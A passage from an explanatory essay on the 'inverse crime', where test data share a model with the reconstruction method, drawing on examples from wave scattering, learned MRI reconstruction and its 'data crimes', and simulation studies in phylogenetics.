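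Wirgin leaves out noise, which can lead to the wrong height even when only one height fits the exact data. The pair 4π and 4.1π also leaves only 0.4 as an exact solution, but a mirror at 0.647 would change each reading by only about 8%. If the real and imaginary parts of each reading contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, the false height fits better than the true one about one time in seven. With 4π and 5π, the closest-fitting false height is near 0.62, where the readings differ from the true ones by 74% and 62%, and the same noise would almost never cause a mistake. In the online exchange *discussion on identifiability and bayesian inference* (2022), a contributor warns that an unknown that the data can barely determine may be as troublesome as one they can't determine at all.

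More frequencies help in harder scattering problems too. *Mathematical analysis and numerical methods for inverse scattering problems* describes these problems as severely ill-posed at one fixed frequency. With data at all frequencies they become stable, meaning that the error in the answer is at most a fixed multiple of the error in the data. But real instruments record only a limited band of frequencies. Lyu, Capdeville and colleagues argue that with such data the general acoustic inverse problem has no unique solution, and they demonstrate the consequences in two-dimensional simulations of full waveform inversion. The ambiguity therefore also arises in problems with more than one unknown.

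### Checking whether the data determine the unknown

A same-model test is well suited to finding this kind of ambiguity. If two different truths produce the same data under a perfect model, the experiment cannot distinguish them, and improving the reconstruction program will not help. The researcher needs another measurement or outside knowledge about the unknown.

One successful run does not rule out the problem. For example, a program might solve ε − ε² = d with Newton's method, which improves a guess step by step, always starting from zero. With a true value of 0.4 it returns 0.4, and the test looks perfect. A true value of 0.6 produces the same measurement, so the program returns 0.4 again. The researcher can see the ambiguity only by trying many true values across the range and plotting the recovered values against them. In this example the two agree up to 0.5, after which the recovered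 value falls as the true value rises.

With several unknowns, the same exercise can show which ones get confused with each other. If the estimate of one rises and falls with the true value of another, the measurements do not separate the two. Starting the program from several initial guesses also helps, because a program that always starts near the true solution will rarely find the false one.

Geophysicists use simulations in this way to plan surveys. In the workflow described in the Groundwater Project's *Synthetic Models*, they start with a best guess at the properties of the ground, compute the data a survey would record, add random errors, and invert the result. They then check whether the image resolves the target well enough. If it doesn't, even with the right forward model, the planned survey probably needs more instruments or a different layout.

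*Regularização, aprendizagem profunda e interdisciplinaridade em problemas inversos mal-postos* (2025), a Portuguese-language text on ill-posed problems, recommends testing an algorithm with the same model first, since an algorithm that fails there will fail everywhere. That reasoning is right when the failure comes from missing information, but it is too strong as a general rule because a method's settings can suit real data better than clean data. For example, UC San Diego notes that Occam's inversion usually gives better results when the simulated data contain noise.

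### What a wrong model costs

Wirgin then considers a linear model fitted to data from a quadratic generator. The equation a₁ε = a₁φ + a₂φ² has the single solution

ε = φ + (a₂/a₁)φ²,

and the relative error is |(a₂/a₁)φ|. The table applies this to the two quadratics used above, with a true value of 0.4.

| Generator | Measurement | Quadratic model returns | Linear model returns | Error of linear model |
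|---|---|---|---|---|
| φ − φ² | 0.24 | 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.24 | 40% |
| φ + 0.5φ² | 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.48 | 20% |

In the first row, the linear model removes the ambiguity and gives one wrong answer. A researcher who took a unique solution as a sign of success would prefer the worse model. Adding terms to the fitted model does not guarantee a correct answer either. If the generator is φ and the fitted model is φ + 0.5φ², the reconstruction returns 0.342, an error of about 15%.

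Wirgin concludes from the formula that anyone who wants to recover the unknown very accurately should ignore the "no connection" rule. He writes that the reconstruction can have "no connection" to the true value if the models are unconnected.

Colton and Kress's rule is about how to make test data, but this argument treats it as advice about which model to fit to measurements. A test is meant to show how large a method's error will be. Suppose the real measurements follow φ + 0.5φ², but the researcher believes they are linear. A same-model test of the linear method gives an error of 0%. A test with quadratic data gives 20% when φ = 0.4, which is the error the method will make on a real object with that value. Wirgin's formula therefore supports the warning against same-model tests, which he set out to refute.

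The result of the second test depends on the choice of generator. If the real ratio a₂/a₁ were 0.05, the error would be 2%, and the test with a ratio of 0.5 would have been far too pessimistic. The requirement of "no connection" does not specify how different the generator should be. Wirgin's version is mild, since his two polynomials share every coefficient up to the point where the shorter one stops. The test in *AdjointFlow* is similar. For wave scattering, the training data come from an eighth-order solver and the test data from fourth- and sixth-order solvers, which match fewer terms of the series for a derivative. Such a difference tests sensitivity to truncation but not to other errors, such as a wrong assumption about what happens at the surface of the object.

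The mirror shows how much such an assumption can matter. The minus sign in Wirgin's reading comes from the perfectly conducting surface. A surface that reflects the wave without reversing its sign, as a rigid wall does with sound pressure, would give +exp(−2ikφ). If such a surface is at 0.4 and the fitted model keeps the minus sign, the solutions are 0.025, 0.275, 0.525 and 0.775 for k = 4π, and 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 for k = 5π. The true height is in neither list, and the lists have no value in common. The heights that best fit both readings together, near 0.29 and 0.51, fit equally well. The same-model test correctly showed that these two frequencies determine the height if the model is right. It did not show that the procedure would return a wrong and ambiguous height for a different surface, although here the researcher would at least notice that no height fits both readings.

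Wirgin solves every equation exactly, so his examples have no approximation errors. In Siltanen's example, the simulation and reconstruction share a grid, and the result is perfect because their approximation errors cancel. *Numerical Methods for the Inverse Problem of Density Functional Theory* (2017) describes the same effect in the problem of finding the potential that gives electrons a known density. When the simulation and the reconstruction use the same finite-difference approximation, the recovered potential is almost exact everywhere. The paper warns that methods relying on this cancellation will probably fail on experimental data. It presents simulations and reconstructions that are similar but not identical, where only some of the errors cancel, as less of a problem.

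### A layer of fluid

*Forward and inverse acoustic scattering problems involving the mass density* (Wirgin, 2019) gives a larger example. A sound wave passes through a flat layer of fluid, and the unknown is a measure of how much the layer's density differs from that of its surroundings. The data come from an exact solution, and the models fitted to them are series in the density difference, cut off after one, two or three terms.

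The one-term model assumes equal densities everywhere, so it cannot recover the difference. The two-term model gives a single answer, which is far from the truth unless the difference is very small. The three-term model gives two answers. One is very close to the truth when the density measure is between −0.2 and 0.2, but its formula changes abruptly as the frequency varies, which makes the better answer hard to identify.

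Combining readings from several wave directions, the remedy that worked for the mirror, is much less reliable here, even though the true density does not depend on direction. Using more directions made the two-term model's answers worse and did not consistently improve the three-term model's. The recovered density also varied with frequency, although the true density did not, and it varied more under the cruder models. Wirgin suggests using this variation to identify the better of the two answers, provided the researcher knows that the real density hardly depends on frequency.

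The error a wrong model causes also depends on which quantity is being recovered. The equal-density model was useless for finding the density, but it could recover the speed of sound in the layer quite accurately, except at very low frequencies or with large density differences. This required narrowing the search range to exclude false solutions, which in practice means already knowing the approximate speed.

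In the density calculations, every solution of the two- and three-term models, including the wrong ones, fits the exact data perfectly. Wirgin observes that a perfect fit and the correct density would coincide if the data came from the same truncated series as the fitted model, which would be an inverse crime. With measured data, he writes, both the inverse crime and the "best" retrieval are impossible. That is close to Colton and Kress's reason for the warning, since the test succeeds under a condition that real data can't meet.

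### Comparing methods under the same model

Wirgin does not claim his examples are universal. He says problems with several unknowns and several measurements quickly become too complicated for this kind of analysis, and extra data do not always remove the ambiguity. He also sees no danger of an inverse crime with real data, because nobody knows the process that generated them. A good model fitted to data from a careful experiment should then come close to the truth, and a same-model analysis can help choose further measurements that eliminate false solutions.

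*Loss Functions for Neural Networks for Image Processing* (2015) offers a different defence. It compares loss functions, the formulas that score a neural network's errors during training, and uses the same process to make the training and test images. The paper concedes that this could count as an inverse crime, but argues that all the networks are trained and tested on images made the same way, so a different forward model might lower the quality of all the results without changing which loss function does best.

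Such an argument needs a test, because a small mismatch can reverse a ranking, as it did with exact inversion and Tikhonov regularization in the two-unknown example. The paper tests it by applying the trained networks to images with different amounts of Gaussian blur, and the relationship between the loss functions held. This is good evidence that the ranking holds for Gaussian blur, but the test doesn't cover blurs of other shapes, such as the streak left by a moving camera.

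## Learned image reconstruction: when the data carry the hidden assumption

Many newer reconstruction methods learn from examples. A researcher simulates the measurements for thousands of known images, then trains a neural network to recover each image from its measurements. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers until the average error on the examples is small. Nobody has to write a forward model into the network, but it learns to undo whatever the simulator did, including its mistakes. If the test data come from the same simulator, those mistakes cancel, as they do on a shared grid. *AdjointFlow* therefore uses the term inverse crime for generating a network's training and test data with the same mathematical model.

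### Learning from pairs instead of a formula

Aspri, Korolev and Scherzer (2019), in *Data driven regularization by projection*, study learning from examples in a form simple enough to analyse, without a neural network. The problem is linear, but the method has no access to the forward model. It has only training pairs, each consisting of an object and its exact measurements. Given new measurements, it proceeds in two steps:

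1. Find the weighted sum of the training measurements that comes closest to the new measurements.
2. Apply the same weights to the training objects.

This works because, in a linear problem, a weighted sum of objects produces the same weighted sum of measurements.

Such a method can commit an inverse crime even though it contains no forward model, as the two-unknown example from the first section shows. Suppose the training pairs come from a simulator whose matrix has 1.01 in the lower right corner. The object (1, 0) gives the measurements (1, 1), and (0, 1) gives (1, 1.01). Simulated test data of (2, 2.01) are the sum of these two measurements, so the method correctly returns (1, 1). The real process, with 1.02 in the corner, turns the same object into (2, 2.02). That is exactly twice the second training measurement, so the method returns (0, 2). This is the same 100% error that exact inversion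 made, because the two training pairs fully determine the simulator's matrix.

If the training pairs come from the real process instead, the second measurement is (1, 1.02), and the method correctly returns (1, 1) from (2, 2.02). The defence therefore works if someone measures real objects whose true properties are already known, but such pairs are very hard to get for the inside of a patient. They also have to be accurate, because an error of 0.01 in one training measurement would change 1.02 back to 1.01 and produce the wrong answer again. Aspri and colleagues assume pairs without noise and leave noisy ones to future research.

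Aspri and colleagues assume training objects varied enough that combinations of them can approximate any object. Seidman proved in 1980 that even then, the reconstruction may not approach the truth as the number of training pairs grows. In many ill-posed problems, some new training measurements are almost exactly combinations of the earlier ones. Only a small remainder distinguishes the new object, and dividing by it amplifies any error. The number of pairs therefore acts like the regularization weight α, and with noisy pairs it has to suit the noise level.

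### Raw scans and stored images

A researcher can avoid artificial objects by training and testing on real images, but those images may already have been processed in a way that happens to suit the method. This is often the case in magnetic resonance imaging (MRI).

An MRI scanner measures the Fourier transform of the image, which describes the image as a sum of waves. These measurements fill a grid called k-space. Its centre holds the long waves that make up broad shapes, and its edges hold the fine detail. Measuring the whole grid is slow, so researchers develop methods that reconstruct the image from part of it. Measuring one sixth of the grid gives an acceleration factor of R = 6.

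To test such a method, a researcher usually takes a complete set of k-space data, discards most of it, reconstructs an image from the rest and compares it with the image from the complete data. This test requires raw scanner data, which only a few public databases offered in the early 2020s. Many more offered finished images, intended for tasks such as outlining organs. Researchers often applied a Fourier transform to these images to create k-space data.

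In a 2021 conference abstract, Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, in *Subtle Inverse Crimes*, warned that this shortcut can make reconstructions look better than they are. Their full study, *Implicit data crimes* (Shimron, Tamir and colleagues, 2022), introduces the name "data crimes" for publications with such biased results, by analogy with the inverse crime. A stored image can differ from the raw measurements in several ways:

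- Many scanners surround the measured k-space with zeros before computing the image. This zero-padding gives a larger and smoother-looking image but adds no detail.
- The scanner combines the signals of several receiver coils into one image of brightness values. The raw data are complex numbers, and this step throws away their phase.
- The scanner or the database may filter the image and compress it, for example as a JPEG.

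Zero-padding that doubles the width and height of k-space leaves the real measurements in the central quarter. Combining the coils is a nonlinear step that fills the rest with new values, so the enlarged grid looks like a complete scan. Researchers choose which points to keep with a sampling pattern, and most patterns favour the centre, which holds the image's broad shapes. These patterns therefore keep a far larger share of the real measurements than their overall sampling rate suggests.

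Shimron and colleagues calculate the effect of padding for sampling patterns that keep 17% of the enlarged grid, which researchers would report as R = 6. With twofold padding, often the scanner's default, a pattern weighted mildly towards the centre keeps 24% of the real measurements and a strongly weighted one keeps 38%, so the true acceleration factors are only 4.1 and 2.6. They also computed k-space from images in public databases and found signs of padding.

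JPEG compression helps in a different way. It describes small blocks of the image as sums of waves and rounds the weights, so that many of them become zero. Modern reconstruction methods assume that an image has this kind of compact description. In the error formula from the first section, compression changes the ground truth x so that the regularization error is small. The mismatch error is also absent, because the reconstruction uses the same Fourier transform that produced the data.

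### The size of the artificial gain

To measure these effects, Shimron and colleagues started with raw data from fastMRI, a public database, and processed them in controlled steps. They then tested three kinds of algorithm. All three look for an image x that minimizes

½|Ex − y|² + λR(x),

where y is the sampled data and E applies the Fourier transform and keeps only the sampled points. R(x) penalizes unlikely images, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The algorithms differ mainly in R:

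- Compressed sensing assumes that a few wavelets, which are short localized waves, are enough to describe the image.
- Dictionary learning builds a collection of small image patches from the sampled scan itself and describes the image with a few of them at a time. It needs no training images.
- The deep learning method, MoDL, trains a neural network on many scans to clean up the image. It alternates the network with steps that bring the image back into agreement with the data.

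Even the deep learning method has the forward model E built in. Shimron and colleagues tuned every algorithm separately for each version of the data, as a researcher would after downloading one database and optimizing for it. Tuning dictionary learning alone took 77,686 runs. The statistics come from 122 knee images of seven people.

The table shows the average error with and without twofold padding at R = 4. The error is a normalized root-mean-square difference from the reference image.

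| Algorithm | Pattern mildly favours the centre | Change | Pattern strongly favours the centre | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 0.0131 → 0.0098 | −26% | 0.0119 → 0.0079 | −34% |
| Dictionary learning | 0.0167 → 0.0106 | −37% | 0.0138 → 0.0080 | −42% |
| Deep learning | 0.0131 → 0.0081 | −38% | 0.0114 → 0.0068 | −41% |

The next table compares uncompressed images with heavily compressed ones, at a JPEG quality setting of 20.

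| Algorithm | R = 2 | R = 3 | R = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed sensing | 0.0091 → 0.0030 (−67%) | 0.0127 → 0.0065 (−48%) | 0.0149 → 0.0091 (−39%) |
| Dictionary learning | 0.0114 → 0.0073 (−36%) | 0.0155 → 0.0117 (−25%) | 0.0195 → 0.0166 (−15%) |
| Deep learning | 0.0064 → 0.0036 (−44%) | 0.0095 → 0.0058 (−39%) | 0.0111 → 0.0071 (−36%) |

The largest artificial improvement in the study's results is 67%, although its abstract gives a maximum of 48%. Few databases would compress medical images this heavily on purpose. At the default quality setting of 75, the error of the deep learning reconstruction for one example image was still 30% lower than without compression, although the two reconstructions looked alike.

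Heavier compression makes the pictures visibly worse, yet the measured error falls. The reference image comes from the same compressed file, so the error only measures how well the method recovers the compressed picture. No score computed from the database can measure what the compression removed, because the database doesn't contain the original.

These figures probably understate the gap between the test results and results on real scanner data. Even the images without padding or compression had lost their phase, because all the experiments use brightness values from a single combined image. In the k-space of such an image, each value determines the one at the opposite point, so about half of the grid is enough to reconstruct the whole image. This symmetry, which real data don't have exactly, makes reconstruction easier in every row of both tables, and the study doesn't measure by how much.

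Shimron and colleagues also applied networks trained on processed images to unprocessed ones, as a hospital might. The resulting images were blurrier, and fine details near the meniscus, a piece of cartilage in the knee, were barely visible. Performance fell by up to 47%. This figure comes from testing the same network on padded and unpadded versions of the test images, and the unpadded version is harder for any network. With the sampling pattern that strongly favours the centre, a network trained and tested on unpadded images had an error of 0.0114, against 0.0068 for one trained and tested on padded images. The 47% drop therefore reflects both unsuitable training data and the greater difficulty of the real task.

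The number of published results with this problem is unknown. Shimron and colleagues say they noticed the practice spreading while reviewing papers, but they give no count. They ask database maintainers to document every processing step, and they advise researchers without raw data to look for padding in k-space and crop it out. Cropping removes the false measurements at the edges, but it can't restore the lost phase or undo the compression.

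### Whether rankings survive a new generator

A researcher may reply that inflated scores do little harm if they rise equally for every method. Zhao, Gallo and colleagues (2015) make a similar argument in *Loss Functions for Image Restoration with Neural Networks* for their comparison of loss functions, which the previous section described under the paper's earlier title. They also cite Colton and Kress's view that the simulation should resemble the physical system as closely as possible. For one task, in which a network enlarges small images, they make those images by blurring photographs and discarding pixels, which imitates what a lens and a sensor do.

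To check the ranking, they widen the blur in the test images from a standard deviation of 3 pixels to 5 and apply the already trained networks. The scores below measure structural similarity to the original photograph, where 1 means identical.

| Loss function used in training | Blur of 3 pixels | Blur of 5 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues' combined loss | 0.9829 | 0.9752 |
| Absolute error | 0.9826 | 0.9744 |
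| Squared error | 0.9816 | 0.9748 |

The combined loss still ranks first, but absolute error and squared error swap places, so the ranking only partly holds. The gaps are only 0.0003 to 0.0013, and without a measure of the spread between images or training runs, there is no way to tell whether the swap is more than chance. The same doubt applies to the combined loss's lead over absolute error.

The defence works only if a new generator shifts all the scores by similar amounts, or at least by less than the gaps between the methods. This is plausible for the loss functions, because the networks have the same design and training images. It is less plausible for the paper's comparison of methods for removing noise from camera data and filling in missing colours, where the best network scores 34.61 decibels and BM3D, an established noise-removal method, scores 34.05. The network trained on images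 with the same simulated noise as the test images, whereas BM3D assumes noise of constant strength. Zhao and colleagues reduce the imbalance by transforming the data to suit BM3D, but the network's lead of 0.56 decibels might disappear on a camera with different noise.

Compressing the images can reverse which MRI reconstruction method has the lower error. At R = 2, deep learning has a 30% lower error than compressed sensing on uncompressed images, but compressed sensing has a 17% lower error on heavily compressed ones. Compressed sensing assumes that the image is sparse. Compression makes the image sparser, and the error of compressed sensing falls by two thirds. At R = 3 and R = 4, deep learning still has the lower error. Padding also changes the margins. With the pattern that mildly favours the centre, the two methods tie on unpadded images, but deep learning has a 17% lower error on padded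 ones. A researcher with only the processed images could not detect either change.

Shimron and colleagues accept that comparing methods on processed data is sometimes useful. They object that papers also report absolute quantities, such as the acceleration factor R, and readers compare these across papers. A researcher might report good images at R = 10 when the effective factor was only 2. A careful researcher who works with raw data can't match that result and may have trouble publishing. So even a fair ranking within one paper can mislead other researchers if nobody discloses how the data were prepared.

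### Changing the solver

*AdjointFlow* tests its method on data from solvers of a different order. The method first computes a rough picture by projecting the measured waves back into the object with a known formula. A neural network trained on simulated pairs then refines the picture in a few steps. The paper acknowledges that in its main experiments the forward model is known exactly and generates the training data perfectly.

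A higher-order solver makes a smaller error. For wave scattering, the table lists the average relative reconstruction error for three kinds of artificial object: the Shepp–Logan phantom (a simplified head made of ellipses), small triangles and overlapping squares.

| Order of the solver for the test data | Shepp–Logan | Triangles | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (same as in training) | 0.379% | 1.108% | 1.143% |
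| 6 | 0.382% | 1.122% | 1.150% |
| 4 | 0.726% | 1.112% | 1.242% |

The fourth-order solver nearly doubles the error for the Shepp–Logan phantom but makes little difference for the other objects. The phantom had the smallest error to begin with, so a small mismatch is easier to see. It also traps waves between its layers, which may let the solver's errors build up.

For seismic imaging, the training data come from a fourth-order solver, and the test set has only ten examples.

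| Order of the solver for the test data | Relative error | Image quality (decibels) | Structural similarity | Data misfit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (same as in training) | 9.7% | 20.530 | 0.676 | 115.63 |
| 2 | 9.7% | 20.515 | 0.676 | 112.39 |

Here the reconstruction is off by nearly 10% even with matching solvers, which could easily hide a small effect of the mismatch.

The change of solver is mild. At the highest frequency in the scattering test, each wavelength covers eight grid points. For a wave travelling along the grid, the error in the second derivative is about 0.4% at fourth order, 0.04% at sixth and 0.004% at eighth. The fourth-order error shortens the simulated wavelength by about 0.2%, which shifts the wave by a fiftieth of a cycle over the ten wavelengths that fit across the domain. That shift can change a reading by about 13%, which roughly agrees with the differences of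 up to 10% that *AdjointFlow* reports between the data sets.

The rough starting picture hardly changes, because it uses only the lowest of the three frequencies. At that frequency each wavelength covers 32 grid points, and the fourth-order error is about 256 times smaller. The method is therefore robust partly because it starts with the data that the change of solver affects least.

A change in the physics can easily have a larger effect. If the true wave speed in the surrounding material differed by 1% from the assumed one, the same calculation gives a shift of a tenth of a cycle and a change of about 62% in a reading. Switching solvers also leaves the equations unchanged. The scattering equation lets only the wave speed vary, and the previous section described a fluid layer whose density no such model could recover. The seismic equation describes sound waves in a fluid, but solid rock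 also carries shear waves, which move the ground sideways. Data simulated from the fluid equation contain no shear waves, whatever the solver's order, so a network trained only on those data gets no examples of them.

The tests also leave out the objects most likely to produce large errors. *AdjointFlow* has a fourth set of scattering objects, based on real brain scans, but changes the solver only for the three artificial sets. When the paper adds 10% random noise to the data, the error for the brain scans rises from 3.4% to 21.6%, while the error for the triangles barely changes. A 10% difference between solvers is not the same as 10% noise, but the brain scans are the most sensitive to changes in the data.

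The tables also include no competing method under the changed solvers, so they can't show whether *AdjointFlow* would still be more accurate. The noise experiments do compare it with a diffusion model, which builds an image gradually from random noise. On clean Shepp–Logan data, *AdjointFlow* has an error of 0.379%, compared with 1.323% for the diffusion model. With 20% noise, the diffusion model is slightly more accurate, with an error of 7.4% compared with 7.8%. For the overlapping squares, *AdjointFlow* has the lower error at every noise level.

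In another experiment in the paper, the training and test data share a similar source of ground truth rather than a solver. The experiment reconstructs images of black holes from measurements by a sparse network of telescopes. The physical simulations that earlier work used for training are not public, so *AdjointFlow* trains on 50,000 images from a diffusion model that was trained on those simulations. A diffusion model also generated the test images. With the sparsest data, *AdjointFlow* reaches 28.8 decibels, compared with 21.7 for the better of two classical methods that use no learned images. The measurements include realistic telescope errors, so this is a serious test of how the methods handle noise. But the network, unlike the classical methods, has learned what a diffusion model's black holes look like. A real black hole might look different, and we can't tell from this test how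 much of the 7-decibel lead would remain.

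## Evolutionary trees: simulating under the model being fitted

Phylogenetics is the study of how species are related. Its inverse problem is to reconstruct the tree of their branching history from the features of living species and sometimes fossils. That history took place long before anyone could record it, so researchers usually test a method by inventing a tree, simulating evolution along its branches, and checking whether the method recovers the tree from the species at the tips.

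The simulation needs a model of evolution, and many of the methods also contain one. Phylogeneticists don't seem to use the term "inverse crime" when the two models match. They discuss the problem as model misspecification, and have argued at length about which simulations favour which methods.

### How programs infer a tree

The data are often DNA sequences in an alignment, a table with one row per species and corresponding positions in the same column. Most fossils have no surviving DNA, so researchers instead record anatomical characters, such as whether a certain bone is present (1) or absent (0), with one column per character.

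Parsimony chooses the tree that needs the fewest changes to explain the table. Suppose species A and B have state 1 and species C and D have state 0. A tree that pairs A with B needs only one change, on the branch between the two pairs, while any other pairing needs two.

Maximum likelihood starts from a substitution model, which gives the probability of each kind of change along a branch. For each candidate tree, the program finds the branch lengths that make the observed alignment most probable, then picks the tree that gives the alignment the highest probability. Bayesian methods use the same models but combine them with a prior and return many plausible trees, which researchers usually merge into a consensus tree.

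The Jukes–Cantor model treats all changes between the four DNA letters alike. The HKY model allows some changes to be more common than others and the letters to have unequal frequencies. A "+G" in a model's name means that positions evolve at different speeds, which follow a gamma distribution.

### Felsenstein's four species

A method is consistent if it is certain to approach the right answer as the data grow. Felsenstein (1978), in *Cases in which Parsimony or Compatibility Methods Will be Positively Misleading*, showed with a four-species example that parsimony can be inconsistent. The true tree pairs A with B and C with D. Each character has two states and changes with probability p on the long branches, which lead to A and C, and with probability q on the short ones, which are the branches to B and D and the central branch between the pairs.

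Only three kinds of character affect which tree is most parsimonious. The table gives their probabilities, calculated from Felsenstein's equations with p = 0.4 and q = 0.1.

| Species that match | Tree that needs the fewest changes | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A with B, C with D | (AB)(CD), the true tree | 0.068 |
| A with C, B with D | (AC)(BD) | 0.124 |
| A with D, B with C | (AD)(BC) | 0.052 |

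Most of the 0.124 comes from A and C changing independently while nothing else changes, which has a probability of 0.4² × 0.9³, or 0.117. A change on the central branch alone, which should reveal the true tree, has a probability of only 0.029.

Parsimony does worse with more data. It returns the true tree less than one time in ten with 100 characters, and less than one time in 10,000 with 1,000 characters. Felsenstein showed that, for q below one half, parsimony converges on (AC)(BD) whenever p² is greater than q(1 − q). That condition holds here, because p² is 0.16 and q(1 − q) is 0.09.

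A method that uses the model can avoid the mistake. Each pair of species gets a score, which is the share of characters in which they match minus the share in which they differ. Under the model, this score is the product of one factor per branch on the path between the two species, with 0.2 for a long branch and 0.8 for a short one. A and B, a true pair, score 0.16, while B and D, which are not a true pair, score 0.512.

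Multiplying the scores of the two pairs in each tree removes this distortion. The true tree gives 0.16 × 0.16 = 0.0256, and each of the others gives 0.0164. All three products contain the same factors for the branches leading to the species, but the wrong pairings also cross the central branch twice, which makes their products smaller.

Maximum likelihood uses the whole table of characters rather than pairs of species. Felsenstein states, without giving the proof, that it is consistent under models of this kind. So if a researcher simulates data on this tree and compares parsimony with likelihood under the generating model, the theorem already implies that likelihood will do better, given enough data. The simulation can still show how much data likelihood needs, or how often it fails with short sequences.

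Felsenstein thought the main weakness of likelihood was that it depends on a believable model of evolution, which he doubted biologists would often have. He therefore did not treat the theorem as a general argument for likelihood. He suggested looking for methods that work reasonably well under many models, and still considered parsimony a candidate where independent changes to the same state are rare.

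### When the models differ

Likelihood loses its advantage in the four-species example if the fitted model is too simple. Suppose the model requires all five branches to have the same probability of change, below one half. On any tree, characters supporting that tree are then more probable than characters supporting either of the other two, by a ratio that is the same for every tree. All remaining characters have the same probability on every tree. The most likely tree is therefore the one with the most supporting characters, which is the tree that parsimony picks. With Felsenstein's data, this version of likelihood also converges on (AC)(BD).

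A more complicated generator can cause similar problems. Suppose half of the characters evolve as before, with long branches leading to A and C, while the other half evolve with long branches leading to B and D. But the pair-score method assumes one set of branch lengths for all characters.

| Tree | Product of scores, one set of branches | Product of scores, two sets of branches |
|---|---|---|
| (AB)(CD), the true tree | 0.0256 | 0.0256 |
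| (AC)(BD) | 0.0164 | 0.0740 |
| (AD)(BC) | 0.0164 | 0.0164 |

The model-based method now returns the wrong tree, and more data would only strengthen its support for that tree. Parsimony does no better, because the three probabilities are still 0.068, 0.124 and 0.052. The model-based method therefore no longer outperforms parsimony as it did in the same-model test.

The choice of tree also affects the comparison. If the two long branches lead to A and B, which really are a pair, the characters that support the true tree have a probability of 0.149, against 0.043 for each alternative, so parsimony looks excellent. But the same characters would have a probability of 0.133 even if the central branch had no length and there were no pair to find. Parsimony tends to join long branches, which happens to be correct on this tree.

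Biologists call the first arrangement of long branches the Felsenstein zone and the second the inverse Felsenstein zone. Lemmon and Moriarty (2004), in *The Importance of Proper Model Assumption in Bayesian Phylogenetics*, examined both in more than 5,000 Bayesian analyses. They used six nested substitution models, meaning that the richer models contain the simpler ones as special cases, and looked at the probabilities the analyses assigned to groups of species.

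In the Felsenstein zone, fitting too simple a model biased these probabilities, but fitting too rich a model did not. In the inverse zone, both biased them, but the bias from too rich a model was smaller and disappeared with longer sequences. The largest biases arose when the fitted model ignored that positions evolve at different speeds. Too simple a model also distorted estimates such as branch lengths, whereas too rich a model made some estimates less precise.

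This asymmetry makes sense because a fitted model that is too rich still contains the generator as a special case, so the test is still close to a same-model test. Real evolution is more complicated than any substitution model, so a realistic generator should contain something the fitted model lacks.

### The dispute over anatomical characters

Researchers have much less idea what model they should use to simulate anatomical characters. The usual model is the Mk model, a version of Jukes–Cantor for characters with k states in which every change of state is equally likely. It also assumes that branches have the same relative lengths for every character, even if some characters evolve faster than others. In reality, the branch leading to bats might have many changes in the forelimbs and few in the teeth, while another branch has the reverse.

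Wright and Hillis (2014), in *Bayesian Analysis Using a Simple Likelihood Model Outperforms Parsimony*, compared Bayesian inference under the Mk model with parsimony, which most researchers still used for anatomical data. They simulated 350 or 1,000 two-state characters on a published tree of 75 species. They used a modified Jukes–Cantor model with shared branch lengths to generate the data, so the simulating model closely matched the fitted one.

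At the lowest rates of evolution, both methods got nearly one branch in five wrong because few characters had changed. Error was lowest at about one expected change per character. At higher rates, error rose for both methods, but more steeply for parsimony, which cannot account for repeated changes on the same branch. The Bayesian method also did better when characters evolved at different speeds. With 75% of the data missing, the methods performed similarly at low rates, but the Bayesian method was much more accurate at high rates.

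The fitted model also matched the generator in how characters were selected. Anatomists usually record only characters that vary between species, which can inflate the estimated rate of evolution. Wright and Hillis removed the unvarying characters from some data sets and set the Bayesian program to correct for exactly that omission. They write that they did not explore the effects of a misspecified model or a wrong correction.

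O'Reilly, Puttick and colleagues at Bristol recall in *Empirical realism of simulated data is more important than the model* (2018) that they had trained in parsimony and suspected a bias, not least because Wright and Hillis had effectively used the Mk model to make their data. So they ran their own test, simulating DNA under the HKY+G model and recoding the four letters as anatomical states. The states therefore had unequal frequencies, which the Mk model doesn't allow, and every character had its own rate of change, whereas the fitted model uses a few rate categories.

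They also discarded simulated data sets whose overall consistency index fell outside the range found in real ones. A character's consistency index is the smallest number of changes it could need on any tree divided by the number it needs on the tree in question. A value of 1 means that the character never changed more often than necessary.

*Bayesian methods outperform parsimony* (2016) reports the same ranking, with the Mk model most accurate, ordinary parsimony second and implied-weights parsimony last. Implied-weights parsimony gives less weight to characters that change repeatedly. However, the Bayesian trees were less resolved, leaving more of the branching order undecided.

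This is a fair test of unequal frequencies and varied rates, but the HKY generator still gives all characters the same relative branch lengths. That was the main objection from Goloboff, Torres and Arias, who developed it in a comment, *Parsimony and model-based phylogenetic methods for morphological data* (2018), and in their own simulation study.

#### A generator that suits parsimony

Goloboff, Torres Galvis and Arias Becerra (2018), in *Weighted parsimony outperforms other methods of phylogenetic inference*, argue that earlier studies simulated anatomy as if it evolved like DNA, under models already known to be unfavourable to parsimony. In their generator, each change is equally likely to fall on any branch of the tree, so where one character changes gives no information about where another does. On these data, ordinary parsimony did as well as the model-based methods or better, and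 implied-weights parsimony clearly beat all the others.

But this generator suits parsimony much as Wright and Hillis's suits the Mk model. In the four-species example, likelihood with equal branches always picks the same tree as parsimony. Tuffley and Steel proved in 1997 that the two methods also agree if every character has its own length for every branch. Goloboff, Pittman and colleagues themselves say in a later paper, *Morphological Data Sets Fit a Common Mechanism Much More Poorly than DNA* (2018), that the two sets of assumptions produce identical distributions of data and that parsimony is well justified under them. Parsimony has no explicit model to copy into a generator, but a researcher can still choose a generator for which parsimony is the right method.

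Explicitly fitting a model with separate branch lengths for each character would take many more parameters than fitting one with shared branch lengths. With 75 species and 350 characters, it would need 51,450 branch lengths (147 × 350) instead of 147.

O'Reilly and colleagues reply that nobody has good quantitative evidence for either generator and that the truth probably lies somewhere between them. They add that if a fully realistic model existed, researchers could fit it to real data and wouldn't need parsimony or the Mk model. They therefore prefer to judge simulated data by how closely it resembles real data, not by the process that made it. When they ran the rival generator's code, the data had too many characters with a consistency index of 1 and too few with an index below 0.5, compared with real data. Parsimony naturally does well on such data.

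Lehtinen and Raerinne (2023) defend a general version of this argument in *Simulated Data in Empirical Science*. They hold that simulated data can be reliable even if the generator does not imitate the real process, as long as the data resemble real data.

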